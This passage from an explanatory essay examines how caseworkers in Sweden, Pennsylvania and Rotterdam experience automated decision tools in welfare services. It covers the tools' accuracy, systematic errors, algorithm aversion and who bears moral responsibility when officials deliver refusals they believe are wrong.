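There is less evidence that delivering the decision itself frustrates officials. Official 1 talked about meeting the graduates but did not say that giving them the result was the hard part. The Allegheny staff decide whether to start an investigation, and a caseworker then visits the family. One supervisor described sending cases for investigation against their own judgement because the scores were high, and then getting complaints from caseworkers. The supervisor found these complaints hard to answer because caseworkers do not see the scores.

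*Saving time for activation or relationships?* (2023) draws on seventeen interviews about social assistance, the last-resort benefit for people without other income, in two Swedish municipalities it calls Västerby and Sydstad. Caseworkers in Västerby now make decisions without meeting the applicant. One recalled that meetings to reject an application often ended in conflict and could be emotionally draining, and was glad to think decisions through "in peace and quiet".

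That is one caseworker's account, and it concerns refusals in general, including those the caseworker agreed with. Refusals that caseworkers believe are wrong are presumably harder to deliver, but neither the Swedish nor the American interviews tested this directly.

#### Being unable to explain it

Official 3 called the Swedish tool a black box and tried to keep explanations to jobseekers short and superficial, to avoid questions the official could not answer. The official would mention the factors and then say, "I think this will be a good decision for you." The jobseeker therefore heard a personal opinion from someone who did not know why the tool had produced the result. A strategist at the agency confirmed that officials could say what information went into the tool but not why it had reached a particular decision, because the decision depended on data about other jobseekers.

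A supervisor in Allegheny County ran the tool several times on what appeared to be the same information and saw the score change from 14 to 7. A screener said that using the score without knowing what went into it was like "religious faith". The county publishes documentation about the tool, but it deliberately told staff little about how the model worked because the designers feared that workers would adjust the data to get the score they wanted.

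Several workers thought they could use the score better if they understood it, and one wanted to see the three factors that had influenced it most. The Swedish case suggests that seeing the factors would not be enough, because officials there saw a list of ten with every result and still could not explain the decisions.

Being unable to explain a result is among the most widely supported of the five sources of frustration. Workers in both countries described it, though they agreed on little else about the tools, and the 2020 review reports that child welfare workers strongly stress the need to explain models to each other and to policymakers. An official can also have this problem with a result that seems reasonable, if the person affected asks for the reasons.

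#### Losing professional standing

Of the officials Carlsson quotes, only Official 1 directly describes a loss of professional standing. Their remark about becoming an administrator fits Lipsky's argument that discretion supports workers' self-regard. Some Allegheny workers also felt that managers defended the tool while undervaluing the workers' expertise.

The clearest evidence comes from software that makes no decisions about anyone, so its users could not complain of absurd ones. *The Digital Welfare State*, a dissertation Kersing completed in 2026, reports on the introduction of a dashboard at Rotterdam's department for work and income. The research included 34 interviews in autumn 2021, with 16 work coaches, 8 team managers and 10 quality officers. The coaches help people on benefits find work. The dashboard shows each coach an overview of their clients, including who has no CV on file,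 who has a driving licence and who has not had a meeting for more than three months.

Many coaches still disliked the dashboard. Kersing distinguishes "client coaches", who see the job as mainly about personal contact and helping each person in depth, from "caseload managers", who want to help as many people as possible and enjoy planning and tracking numbers. Most coaches were closer to the first type and felt that the dashboard was pushing them towards the second. They estimated that dashboard-related administration now took 70 to 80% of their time, leaving the rest for personal contact. Managers sent out weekly lists of missing data. One coach used the first meeting with a new client to fill in what the dashboard required and did not really get to know the person until the second meeting.

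The caseload managers, by contrast, liked the dashboard because it gave them a feeling of control. So whether a coach felt a loss depended partly on what the coach thought the job was for. Coaches were also discontented because they had about 120 clients each, when they thought 80 would be manageable, and because the pandemic had added to the pressure. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), an ethnographic study of an American agency, also stresses that time pressure and scarce resources shape how workers make decisions with software.

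The AUTO-WELF project has studied automated welfare services in Austria, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Italy, Poland, Portugal and Sweden. Its policy brief, *Getting people involved in welfare automation*, reports that many caseworkers feel they are losing their specialist knowledge, and that new systems often bring extra tasks and stress. This suggests that the experience is common in Europe, but the brief contains no quotations or figures to show how common.

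Some social workers object to automated decisions without having experienced a bad one. All the practitioners in *Reimagining AI in Social Work* (2024) rejected AI support for major decisions because they believed that only humans should make them. One stressed how horrible it can feel to think that a machine is deciding about you. An official with this conviction would probably notice a machine's mistakes quickly and be reluctant to excuse them. Most of Carlsson's officials, however, did not share it and saw a benefit in giving everyone the same assessment.

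### Is it moral distress?

**Moral distress** is psychological stress from the ethical side of a person's work, typically from being prevented from doing what they think is right. Andrew Jameton, writing about nursing in 1984, defined it as what happens when people cannot act on their moral beliefs. Some later researchers found this too narrow, because it leaves out people who face a dilemma and do not know what is right. The definition is also too broad, because it includes people who act against their beliefs without being troubled.

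Moral distress is easy to confuse with other kinds of unhappiness at work. Imagine four officials who each have to tell the engineer from the earlier example that she is too far from the labour market:

- One is annoyed because the software has blocked an obvious solution and made a simple case complicated. This is frustration, which need not have anything to do with morality.
- Another cannot sleep because she believes that the agency is wronging the engineer and that she is taking part in it. This is moral distress.
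- A colleague with far too many clients is exhausted and no longer cares much what happens to any of them. If this lasts, it is burnout.
- The most experienced official in the office is hurt that a program now makes a judgement that used to be his. This is resentment at lost status.

If the tool began to get every case right, the second official would feel much better. The experienced official might feel worse.

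The interviews clearly show frustration. Carlsson reports it directly, and the workers in Pennsylvania and Rotterdam describe it in detail. Carlsson's interviews only suggest moral distress. In the quoted passages, Official 1 talks about the robot's mistakes and the official's own record, but does not mention guilt or what later happened to the graduates. These remarks fit frustration and injured professional pride at least as well as they fit moral distress. Official 2's concern for people with limited Swedish is moral, but the official does not say it caused any stress.

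The Allegheny interviews come closer. Some workers made decisions against their judgement and worried about the effects on families and on the caseworkers who had to investigate. This fits Jameton's definition and may also fit the stricter one, but Kawakami and colleagues did not set out to test whether the worry amounted to psychological stress.

The evidence for burnout is weaker still. Managers and quality officers in Rotterdam said that most coaches were in "survival mode", but they blamed the number of clients. Official 1's remark about being an administrator and the Allegheny workers' complaints about how managers treated their expertise may plausibly reflect resentment at lost status. But in both cases the workers also thought that clients or families were getting worse decisions, and interviews cannot easily separate the two motives. A questionnaire measuring each one could separate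 them better, but these studies relied on interviews and observation.

Much clearer accounts of moral distress come from a Swedish agency where people, not software, made the decisions. In 2015 the government told the Social Insurance Agency to reduce the average number of sick days. Over the following years, the agency's rejections of claims after 180 days of sickness increased fivefold. Almost all of the fourteen caseworkers interviewed from this period were concerned about what happened to sick people who lost their benefits. About half coped by keeping their feelings separate from their work. One said, "I am not hired to be a fellow human." The others could not keep their feelings separate. Many of them admitted to making decisions they could not justify, and all of them had resigned, were on sick leave or had taken leave of absence.

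Strict rules applied by human officials can therefore cause severe moral distress even without an automated decision system. The same research argues that the agency's reorganisation also helped reduce this distress. Detailed guidelines left caseworkers with less to decide, teams shared responsibility for cases, and caseworkers met far fewer claimants, so they saw less of how rejections affected people. It could not establish whether the agency intended this effect or how strong it was.

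An automated system could work in a similar way, because an official can think of the decision as the computer's. Staff might then be calm because they no longer felt that the results had anything to do with them, so their lack of distress would be weak evidence that the decisions were good.

### Staff who welcomed automation

Many staff in Västerby and Sydstad were pleased with what automation had done for them. The software in both places follows fixed routines. In Västerby it suggests a decision based on the details in an application for social assistance, while in Sydstad it mostly transfers the application into the caseworkers' own system.

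A caseworker in Västerby said that each caseworker there now handled 150 to 170 households, compared with perhaps 30 in another municipality. First-time applicants are meant to see a job coach within a day of applying, whereas before they could wait several weeks. The coaches no longer have to discuss money with clients, and one said this gave them "luxury time" to work on motivation and education.

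Caseworkers in Sydstad had more time for clients and found it easier to build a relationship with them when they did not have to question their documents. They mainly credited the decision to stop routinely asking for all the paperwork, rather than the robot. "In itself, the robot has not made any difference," one said.

The Sydstad caseworkers also had a new complaint. Their managers wanted them to spend 30% of their time on contact with clients, and the caseworkers felt obliged to meet every client once a month. One thought some clients needed a meeting only every third month and wanted to decide this personally. "I feel controlled," the caseworker said. The limit on the caseworker's discretion came from a management target rather than the software's output.

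*Saving time for activation or relationships?* notes that social assistance is easier to automate than much other social work because it mainly provides money and many of the tasks are administrative. The difference between the two groups is probably due in large part to the employment service's tool contradicting caseworkers' views of what someone is capable of, which a program that checks whether an application meets set conditions does not do. Still, Official 3 at the employment service appreciated getting a result immediately. Officials may be glad to hand over paperwork but still object when software takes over their assessment of a person.

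Interviews with current staff can also make an office seem more contented than it was when the system arrived. Some caseworkers in Västerby who wanted to work more closely with clients had already left. At the Social Insurance Agency, almost all the critics had started before the stricter assessments, while its defenders had generally joined more recently and learned the job under the new rules. The researcher there recruited caseworkers through online advertisements, which reached people who were no longer at work but may also have attracted those with the strongest grievances. In Allegheny County, workers said that they discussed the tool's behaviour critically less often than before and believed that they were less likely to disagree with it. They said this was partly because they had got used to the tool and partly because they had given up hope of improving it.

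## Whether machine errors differ from human errors

The Swedish officer said that "we all make mistakes", but never the kind the tool makes. Researchers can partly check this claim, which might mean that the tool is wrong more often than officials are, that it is wrong about different people, or that it repeats a mistake in every similar case where a person might make it once.

### How often the Swedish tool was wrong

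The agency reported that the tool was right in 68% of cases and officials in 50%. It is doubtful that both figures came from the same test, so they may not show whether the tool errs less often than officials. Berman and colleagues found that the agency had never published a comparison of officials with the neural network it was using. It had compared officials with a much simpler model that used ten pieces of information. In that study, officials chose among five possible lengths of unemployment, whereas the 68% comes from a question with only two answers, which is easier to get right by chance. The study put the simple model's accuracy at 66% but gave no overall figure for officials, so the origin of the 50% is unclear.

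The 68% accuracy figure is for predicting whether a person would have a job after six months. The agency counted "too near the job market" as correct if the person had a job by then, and either of the other two results as correct if the person was still unemployed. Random results would have been right 57% of the time. About 82% of the people in the data were still unemployed after six months, so judging every jobseeker to need support would have been right that often.

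The tool therefore scored lower than a rule that uses no information about anyone. That rule would be useless to the agency, which cannot pay for support for everybody and sets the tool's limits partly to control numbers. But the tool's 68% is much less impressive compared with that rule's score than compared with 50%.

The table below reconstructs who the errors would affect among 1,000 jobseekers. The agency published no overall error rates, so the table uses the rates that Berman and colleagues give for men and women. The tool judged 67% of the people who stayed unemployed to need support (the true positive rate), along with roughly 29% of those who found work (the false positive rate). The researchers estimated the second rate from other figures because the agency had not saved the original data.

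| Result from the tool | Still unemployed after six months | In work after six months | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs support | 550 | 50 | 600 |
| Too near the job market | 270 | 130 | 400 |
| Total | 820 | 180 | 1,000 |

The 550 and 130 correct results together make up 68% of the total. The tool was right about nine times in ten when it classified someone as needing support, but wrong about two times in three when it classified someone as too near the job market to need it. This is some evidence for the officer's complaint about people with hardly any education whom the tool classified as able to manage alone.

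The officer complained mainly about graduates classed as "too far away". The 68% figure doesn't measure this kind of error, because the agency's calculation treats "suitable for Prepare and Match" and "too far away" as the same answer. Berman and colleagues found no published figure for how well the tool distinguished the two, although that distinction decided whether the graduates got a place.

The 270 is probably too high. When the agency checked case files by hand, 20–25% contained notes about a job or full-time studies that its registers lacked, according to *Prediction versus Discretion* (Rambjer, 2025), an economist's study of the same tool. Some people who look unemployed in the table had therefore found work. The result also depends on who the jobseekers are. Rambjer studied people who became unemployed in 2022 and left out several groups with weaker prospects. Tax records suggest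 that about 56% of the people in the study would find full-time work within six months without a programme, so "too near" would have been right far more often for them.

Accuracy also varied between groups:

| Group | Accuracy of the tool | Accuracy of random results | Share of those still unemployed whom the tool judged to need support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young people | 56% | 44% | 47% |
| Born in Sweden | 61% | 48% | 54% |
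| Born abroad | 73% | 67% | 76% |
| With disabilities | 81% | 80% | 87% |

The tool did barely better than chance for people with disabilities, even though it looks most accurate for that group. It classified nearly all of them as needing support, including about 79% of those who went on to find work. According to the agency's own reports, people with disabilities were also more likely to be wrongly refused support. This can be consistent with the 87% figure because few of them were rated "too near", but the same kind of reconstruction suggests that more than four in five of those who were given that rating were still unemployed six months later.

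*The (Un)Predictability of Early (Un)Employment* (Kuikka) reports a similar problem in Finnish population data. The models' overall accuracy came mainly from people who had jobs. Their predictions were wrong for most of the unemployed, who are the people an employment service deals with.

Rambjer, citing the agency, reports that the Swedish model that replaced the network in April 2023 is right 74.9% of the time. The agency had already tested a fairly simple model, a small decision tree combined with six linear formulas, that reached 74%. Berman and colleagues conclude that officials could have had a tool they understood without losing accuracy.

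### Whether officials are wrong about different people

The agency's comparison with the simple model may help explain the officer's "never". The model identified about 60% of the people who became long-term unemployed, and officials identified about 10%. But the model also wrongly predicted long-term unemployment for about 15% of the others, while officials did so for only about 3%. For shorter periods there was no clear difference.

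Officials rarely predicted long unemployment for anyone, so they would hardly ever call an employable graduate "too far away". They also failed to recognise nine out of ten people who did stay unemployed for a long time. The officer may therefore have been right about never making the first kind of mistake, while often making the second.

The best evidence on whether people and models fail in the same cases comes from a German study, *Predicting Re-Employment* (van den Berg, Kunaschk and colleagues, 2023). It compared two predictions of whether each of 1,158 people who had recently lost their jobs would find work within six months. Caseworkers made one prediction, usually after a first meeting that averaged about 50 minutes. The other came from a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) trained on administrative records from the year before. The model was right in 64.7% of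 cases and the caseworkers in 59.7%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The two predictions agreed in only about 60% of cases. Since there were just two possible answers, one of them had to be right whenever they disagreed. That is enough to work out roughly how the errors overlapped, per 1,000 jobseekers:

| | Caseworker right | Caseworker wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 420 | 225 |
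| Model wrong | 175 | 180 |

The caseworker had the right answer for 175 of the people the model got wrong, about half of the model's errors, and could fairly say of these cases, "I would not have made that mistake." But the model was right about roughly 225 people whom the caseworker got wrong. The errors therefore fall largely on different people, and the caseworkers made slightly more of the errors that only one of the two made.

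The caseworkers knew something that the records lacked, but adding their predictions to the model's helped only a little. In van den Berg and colleagues' study, it raised the share of the variation in outcomes explained from 8.4% to 10.2%. Adding the jobseekers' own expectations instead was more informative, raising the share to 13%.

### Cases that nobody foresaw

Two errors can have the same result and still differ in kind. An official and a model might both wrongly expect a graduate to stay unemployed, the official because of a poor interview and the model because of her postcode. Ali Alkhatib and Michael Bernstein argue in *Street-Level Algorithms* (2019) that software also fails in a characteristic way. Their title adapts Lipsky's term to software that makes decisions about people directly, and their examples include YouTube video moderation and bail recommendations.

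An official facing an unfamiliar case can stop, ask what the rule is for, and adjust it before deciding. An algorithm applies the dividing line it already has. That line can change only after somebody has noticed the error and corrected or retrained the software, and by then the person affected has already received the decision.

Suppose the engineer from the earlier example has been registered for 600 days because her old contract barred her from working for competitors until last week. Long registration normally suggests that employers have turned someone down repeatedly. An official who hears about the contract can see that this reasoning does not apply to her. The tool has no field for such contracts, so it treats her like anyone else registered for 600 days with a similar record.

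Retraining may not correct the error either, because an agency sees only what follows the decision it made. If it refuses her a place and she stays unemployed, the new data will seem to confirm that she was far from the job market. Nobody will know whether a provider could have found her a job.

This argument supports the officer's "that kind of mistake" better than any accuracy figure does. But the freedom to reinterpret a rule also let the Dutch department head conclude that a student who owned a car needed no grant. Fixed software would not have invented that reason. Alkhatib and Bernstein also wrote before agencies had capable language models, which can discuss the purpose of a rule and apply it to a contract that its designers never thought of, if someone tells them about the contract.

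Often nobody writes such facts down. For *Discretion and Public Digitalisation*, Petersen (2021) spent three years doing fieldwork in two Danish municipalities and found that caseworkers use discretion when they gather, share and record information, as well as when they make decisions. *We Would Never Write That Down*, one of the papers in this dissertation, is about how caseworkers classify unemployed people and what that means for AI.

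A case file contains what one official chose to record, often for colleagues who could ask about the rest. A caseworker might leave out a suspicion that a client drinks, because the client can read the file or because the suspicion could be unfair. A model trained on such files lacks this information, so its results will sometimes look absurd to the people who have it. Recording everything would prevent some of these errors, but it would also turn rumours and passing impressions into permanent data about people.

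### Errors in fluent text

Officials use language models to summarise notes and draft documents as well as to make recommendations, which has brought a different kind of error into casework. Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026), in *Fault Lines*, interviewed 17 policymakers, practitioners and other specialists in the United Kingdom about AI in local public services. One described a social worker who had used Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, to summarise an assessment of someone's care needs. The summary "called out something completely different". The social worker noticed because she read it, and the interviewee thought the person might otherwise have got the wrong care plan.

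This is a second-hand account of a single case, so it does not show how often such errors happen. The councils could not have supplied a rate. Lyu and colleagues report that error rates and the work of correcting mistakes rarely come up in councils' discussions of AI. Some staff also paste case notes into public chatbots without permission, and errors from that use are even less likely to be counted.

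Researchers can measure some of these errors by changing one fact and comparing the results. Sam Rickman did this in *Evaluating Gender Bias in Large Language Models in Long-Term Care* (2025), using an English local authority's real care notes on 617 people. Rickman produced versions of the notes that differed only in the person's gender, had several language models summarise them, and compared 29,616 pairs of summaries. Google's Gemma described men's health problems more often and more directly, so a woman with identical needs could appear to need less help. Meta's Llama 3 showed no such difference. Both models are now old, and their different results are a reason to test each new model before drawing conclusions about language models in general.

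Each summary in that experiment could look plausible on its own. A social worker who read only the woman's summary would see a reasonable account of someone who was coping fairly well. The Swedish tool's worst results attracted attention because they contradicted what the official could see, but a wrong summary can shape what the official sees, especially if a colleague who never met the person uses it to make the decision months later.

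### The same mistake every time

Jobseekers can usually ask for another appointment with an official, and claimants can usually ask for a review. These second chances help more if officials' errors are independent, meaning that one official's mistake doesn't make another's more likely.

Suppose 1,000 people are entitled to a benefit, and each official wrongly refuses 10% of the entitled people they assess. The first official refuses 100. If a second official assesses those 100 cases afresh, 10 people, or 1% of the original 1,000, are still wrongly refused.

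Suppose instead that a program with the same 10% error rate as the officials decides the cases. It also refuses 100 people, but if the agency runs it again on the same data, it refuses the same 100, so asking again doesn't help. An error that a system repeats in every case with the same features is called a **systematic error**.

Real officials are less independent than this because they have the same training and guidelines, and a reviewer often starts from the first official's notes. Suppose that every official gets the same 50 of the 1,000 cases wrong, and that the other 50 errors are independent. A second look would then leave about 53 people without the benefit, compared with 10 if all the errors were independent and 100 with no second look.

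Berman and colleagues note that the network in the Swedish tool always gives the same output for the same input. A repeated assessment therefore gave the same result unless the person's data or the limits had changed, or random assignment near the limits led to a different one. Sending the jobseeker to a different official would not change the result. Language models, by contrast, usually generate text partly at random, so they can summarise the same notes in different ways.

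Repeated errors affect groups as well as individuals. Rambjer found that the tool recommended programmes to immigrants more often than their actual chances of finding work justified, compared with people born in Sweden. A skewed model affects everyone in the group, in every office, rather than only the people who meet a particular prejudiced official.

#### What inconsistent officials cost

When officials decide instead of a machine that repeats the same error, the outcome often depends on which official a person happens to get. In Rambjer's data, jobseekers booked a time for a remote meeting without knowing which official they would get, so officials met broadly similar people. Yet some officials left 71% of jobseekers to look for work on their own, while others left as many as 97%. Some of this spread is chance, because each official made only about 150 decisions on average. But the officials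 had all seen the tool's recommendation, which should have made their decisions more alike.

They were also not obviously better at finding the people in most need, since only about one in five did better than the tool would have alone.

Such differences existed long before the tool. Riksrevisionen's *Effektiviteten i förmedlingsverksamheten*, an audit of the employment service, found that some officials focused much more than others on getting people to apply for jobs. If all officials had matched the top quarter in this, about 4% more jobseekers would have been in work after two years, although the auditors thought the real gain would be smaller because some would take jobs that others would have got. Riksrevisionen also urged the agency to allocate expensive programmes more uniformly and accurately, and noted that officials seldom used the assessment tool they had at the time.

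One advantage of a repeated error is that an agency can find everyone it affected. The Swedish agency, for example, was able to review the participants after its data fault of 2020. If an agency discovers that a tired official misjudged people on Friday afternoons, it has no comparable way to find them. One of Lyu and colleagues' interviewees similarly argued that prejudice stays hidden in a person's mind, whereas an AI tool can be checked for it.

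That advantage exists only if someone checks the results. The Swedish National Audit Office's *Automated decision-making in public administration* (2020) found that automation usually made decisions more efficient and legally certain, but that agencies did too little to control and follow up the results. Without such checks, a systematic error can continue for years, and officials' complaints may be the only warning an agency gets.

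### Why a machine's mistakes seem worse

Experiments suggest that people would judge the tool more harshly than a colleague who made the same mistakes, and that mistakes in apparently easy cases are especially damaging.

*Automation Failures on Tasks Easily Performed by Operators Undermine Trust in Automated Aids* (Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson, 2006) tested how errors on easy tasks affect trust in an automated aid. Participants searched for targets on a screen with the aid's help. The aid missed easy targets for one group and only difficult ones for another. The first group trusted the aid less and disagreed with it more on difficult targets, where they most needed help, and their overall performance suffered. A second experiment found the same effect when the aid reported easy targets that were not there.

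An employment officer can easily see that a graduate with relevant experience has good job prospects. If a tool that ranks jobseekers by their prospects places her near the bottom, the officer will probably trust it less with everyone else. But cases that are easy for people are often hard for the tool. The officer can recognise a strong CV at a glance, while the tool uses registration times and postal areas. Its error about the graduate is therefore weak evidence about how well it ranks people whose prospects are hard for anyone to judge.

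**Algorithm aversion** is Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's term for the tendency to reject an algorithm too readily, especially after seeing it err. In their *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), participants made forecasts, for example of how well applicants to a business school would do there. They could earn money for accuracy and chose whether to rely on a statistical model or on human forecasts. In the first experiment, about two-thirds of those who had not seen the model's forecasts chose the model. Only about a quarter of those who had seen it forecast, and sometimes miss, chose it, although it was more accurate than they were. Many participants believed that people were better than the model at learning from mistakes.

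Later experiments have only partly confirmed this result. In *Watch Me Improve* (2021), Berger and colleagues found that people relied equally on human and algorithmic advisers they did not know. A difference appeared only after people had seen the advisers err, and it disappeared if the adviser visibly improved. In *Algorithm Aversion in Delegated Investing* (2023), Germann and Merkle found no aversion to algorithms. Participants choosing between a human fund manager and an investment algorithm cared mainly about returns, and after a bad result they did not lose confidence in the algorithm any faster than in the manager. People may be more tolerant when only money is at stake and results obviously depend partly on luck, but neither condition holds for an official who has to tell someone that they will not get help.

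People also generalise more from a machine's mistake than from a person's. Longoni, Cian and Kyung ran 13 experiments with 3,724 participants for *Algorithmic Transference* (2023). Participants read about a mistake that an AI system or an official had made in a public service, such as the allocation of benefits, and judged how likely another system or another official was to fail too. They generalised more from the AI system's mistake because they thought AI systems differed less from one another than people do.

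Whether this is a bias depends on the second system. If two offices run the same program, a mistake in one is strong evidence about the other, because the program gives the same output for the same input. One official's mistake is much weaker evidence about a colleague. But participants extended the blame to separate systems, which may have different designers and data. A Swedish officer who distrusts the current model because of what the 2020 network did may be making the same inference, although the two models differ in important ways.

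Most participants in these experiments were members of the public judging unfamiliar tasks. An experienced official has better grounds than they did for calling a result wrong, and more reason to resent it. The experiments can explain why people react so strongly to a tool's mistakes, but they cannot show that the Swedish officer was mistaken about the graduates.

### Can an official know that they have never made such a mistake?

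Officials need feedback to know whether their decisions were wrong, and the work provides very little. By 2022, according to Rambjer, jobseekers at the Swedish agency's central offices had no personal official. Those expected to look for work on their own were reassessed every six months by whoever was available. If they joined a programme, a local office took over. An official who wrongly sent someone away would usually never see that person again.

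Even an official who followed every case would not see what would have happened if they had decided differently. If an official refuses a man support and he finds a job after a year, the refusal looks harmless, even though he might have found one after three months with support. The agency tried to solve this problem for the tool by randomly assigning people near the tool's cut-offs to receive support or not. Nobody has run a similar experiment on individual officials' judgements, so there is much less evidence of their errors.

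Officials notice the tool's errors, but mainly the absurd ones. If 1% of results were absurd, an official who saw 1,000 a year would meet ten, or nearly one a month, which is enough to become a regular topic in the office. The same official might make many more errors that year and not hear of any. Officials who compare the two records from memory are therefore comparing the tool's worst errors with a record of their own work that omits most of their mistakes.

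The German figures show how misleading this can be. The model made roughly 355 errors per 1,000 people, and in about 180 of those cases the caseworkers had made the same wrong prediction, so the result would have seemed sensible to them. Caseworkers would have disagreed with the model in about 400 cases, but the model was right in about 225 of these, so disagreement alone was no sign that it had failed. However, the study did not record how strongly the caseworkers held their views, and they may have been right more often about the results they would have called insane.

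The officer's claim is most believable as a claim about the reasons for a decision. An official who has talked to a graduate about her work and knows that employers want her skills is unlikely to call her too far from the labour market because of her postcode or her time on the register. The official could still be wrong about her, perhaps because she interviews badly or the local employer is about to close. But the official could explain that mistake to her, and she could argue with it.

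## Who is responsible for a decision the official thinks is wrong

Officials who are sure a result is wrong can be mistaken, but suppose one is right. He meets the engineer from the earlier examples, whose job chance of 44% is below the 47% limit. He learns that a clause in her old contract explains her 600 days on the register. A provider would have found her a job within weeks. Under the 2020 rules he cannot give her a place himself, and the working group that can make exceptions rarely does. He tells her the answer is no, and when she asks for written reasons, she gets the standard letter with his signature.

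People are **morally responsible** for something when they can properly be praised or blamed for it. Philosophers usually attach conditions to this. *Designing for Responsibility* (Sattlegger, van den Hoven and Bharosa, 2022) gives three: people must understand the moral significance of what they do, act freely, and know enough to be aware of the consequences. The political theorist Dennis Thompson also requires that a person's actions or omissions helped cause the outcome. These conditions raise four questions about the official: whether he caused the refusal, whether he controlled it, whether he knew it was wrong, and whether he could have declined to take part without intolerable consequences for himself.

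### What the official did and could have done

*Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (Rubel, Castro and Pham, 2021) counts people as causally responsible for an event if their action is a key part of its explanation. The engineer was refused because of the limit, the network's estimate and the missing information about her contract. The official's letter explains only how she learned of the refusal. If he had been ill that day, a colleague would have sent the same letter.

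The answer changes if we ask about a narrower outcome than the refusal. Thompson's *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014) gives the example of an oil spill, where it may be impossible to find one person who caused the environmental harm but much easier to find who skipped a safety precaution. Similarly, if the outcome is that the agency never learned about the engineer's contract, the official may be the only cause, because nobody else knew about it.

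He had no control over the result, but he could decide whether to ask the working group for an exception, whether to put the contract in her file, what other support to arrange, and how honestly to explain the decision to her.

Officials who work with complex software often have no way to judge its output. Sattlegger and colleagues draw on van den Hoven's earlier argument that such officials cannot give reasons for overruling the system that are independent of it. The engineer's official is better placed because she told him about the contract, so he cannot plead ignorance. A colleague who never asked about her 600 days could, which seems to reward the colleague for not asking.

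Van den Hoven argues that officials should act on a system's output only after investigating whether the system is acceptable, with an effort proportional to the harm a mistake could do. But the Swedish agency did not tell officials how accurate the tool was for different groups, so a conscientious official could not have investigated it very thoroughly. Van den Hoven therefore says that designers also have a duty not to make it impossible for users to meet their obligations.

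The official could lose his job for refusing to send the letter, and the engineer would get the same letter from someone else. Asking for an exception would take him perhaps half an hour and somewhat annoy his manager, so he has little excuse for not asking, even though he has a good one for sending the letter.

### The case for holding the official responsible

The simplest view is that the official is responsible for the decision because he signed the letter. He took the job knowing that it involved delivering refusals. The engineer also needs somebody who has to answer to her. Rubel and colleagues argue that being responsible means that others may demand that you explain your intentions and reasons. If officials could disown any letter they disagreed with, nobody could rely on what a public agency writes.

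American courts have applied a version of this view to judges. Eric Loomis challenged his prison sentence in Wisconsin because the judge had seen a score from COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk of reoffending. In 2016 the state's supreme court upheld the sentence because the judge had given other, independent reasons for it. The court also prohibited judges from using COMPAS scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. Rubel and colleagues read the ruling as leaving responsibility squarely with the judge.

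But unlike the judge, who could have passed a different sentence, the official handling the engineer's case could not have reached a different result. If the engineer asks him why she was refused, he has no reasons of his own to give.

*Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (Loi and Spielkamp, 2021) describes a public employee who uses software to rank job applicants. Her managers have trained her badly, given her little time and encouraged her to use the software for every case. She can truthfully explain why she relied on it, but no reasonable applicant would be satisfied with the explanation. Applicants can demand an answer from her department, but not from her boss or the developer, even though they made the choices that matter.

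The view also removes a protection that civil servants traditionally received in return for obedience. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (Schmitz and Bryson, 2025) describes the sociologist Max Weber's ideal civil servant, who carries out an order as if he agreed with it. In return, he bears little or no blame for acts that comply with the rules, because responsibility passes up to people who answer to voters. The engineer's official has also obeyed, but his signature still exposes him to blame.

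#### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the term **moral crumple zone** for the person nearest to an automated system who is blamed when it fails, although they had little control over it. Blaming this person protects the system's reputation. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

Elish's first example is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. Even the presidential commission, which found systemic problems at the plant, emphasised the operators' failures and thought the equipment was good enough.

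The operators made the accident worse, and Elish does not deny it. The mistake was to focus on them and overlook the people who designed the control room or postponed repairs to save money. If a newspaper reported the engineer's refusal and printed the letter, readers would similarly see only one name. The crumple zone idea helps explain why they might blame the person named, but not how much blame that person deserves.

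### The excuse that he could not change it

Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner (2021) write in *Computer Says No* that "[r]esponsibility can never exceed the scope for decision-making." They argue that employees cannot take responsibility for a system's results unless they know enough to question those results and have the authority to counteract them. The engineer's official has some of the knowledge but almost none of the authority, so on this view he is not to blame for the refusal.

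An official who has no power over a decision can still have a duty to report it, and he might be to blame if he doesn't. Suppose that 200 officials each deliver five refusals a year that they have good grounds to think wrong. None of them could have changed those refusals alone, but together they know of 1,000 such refusals, and their managers may know of none. If each official spent half an hour reporting each case, the agency would have a file that was hard to ignore.

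The duty to report problems is less demanding when no one reads the reports. Some of the child welfare workers in Allegheny County gave up after getting no reply to their comments, and it would be harsh to blame them for not sending another.

His job includes delivering refusals, but that does not settle the matter either. Sattlegger and colleagues quote the philosopher Ibo van de Poel's extreme example of Adolf Eichmann, who had the task of getting Jews transported to concentration camps but no moral obligation to carry it out. A mistaken refusal of job support is far less serious. Officials normally have good reason to apply rules they disagree with, because otherwise people's treatment would depend on which official they happened to meet. That reason becomes weaker as the harm from applying the rules grows.

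### Designers, managers and the problem of many hands

Other people had the control the official lacked. The government ordered the tool, developers built the network, and managers set the limits. Someone also decided that officials could not override a "no" on their own, and someone wrote the letter.

So many officials contribute to a decision, in so many ways, that it is hard even in principle to say who is responsible for it. *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (Thompson, 1980) calls this **the problem of many hands**. Thompson rejected two common solutions. The first is to hold the person at the top responsible, but leaders who publicly "take responsibility" usually suffer few consequences (Thompson, 2014), and the search for others who are responsible then often stops. The second is to hold only the organisation responsible, which means all its members are equally to blame or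 all are excused, including both the official who reported a problem and the manager who ignored him.

Thompson prefers to look for the individuals responsible, and thinks their excuses are weaker than they seem. Executives can be responsible for a subordinate's mistake without having foreseen that particular mistake, because some kinds of failure are so common in organisations that any competent official should expect them. Any manager could have foreseen that some jobseekers would tell officials something important that the tool had no field for, even though no manager could have foreseen this engineer and her contract. Because a rule stopped officials from acting on such facts, some wrong refusals were predictable.

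The managers have a reasonable defence. They wanted jobseekers to be treated the same everywhere, and they had a limited budget. Each of them contributed only a little to the engineer's refusal, and some may have argued against the rule. Thompson accepts that an organisation can do more harm than all its members are individually to blame for.

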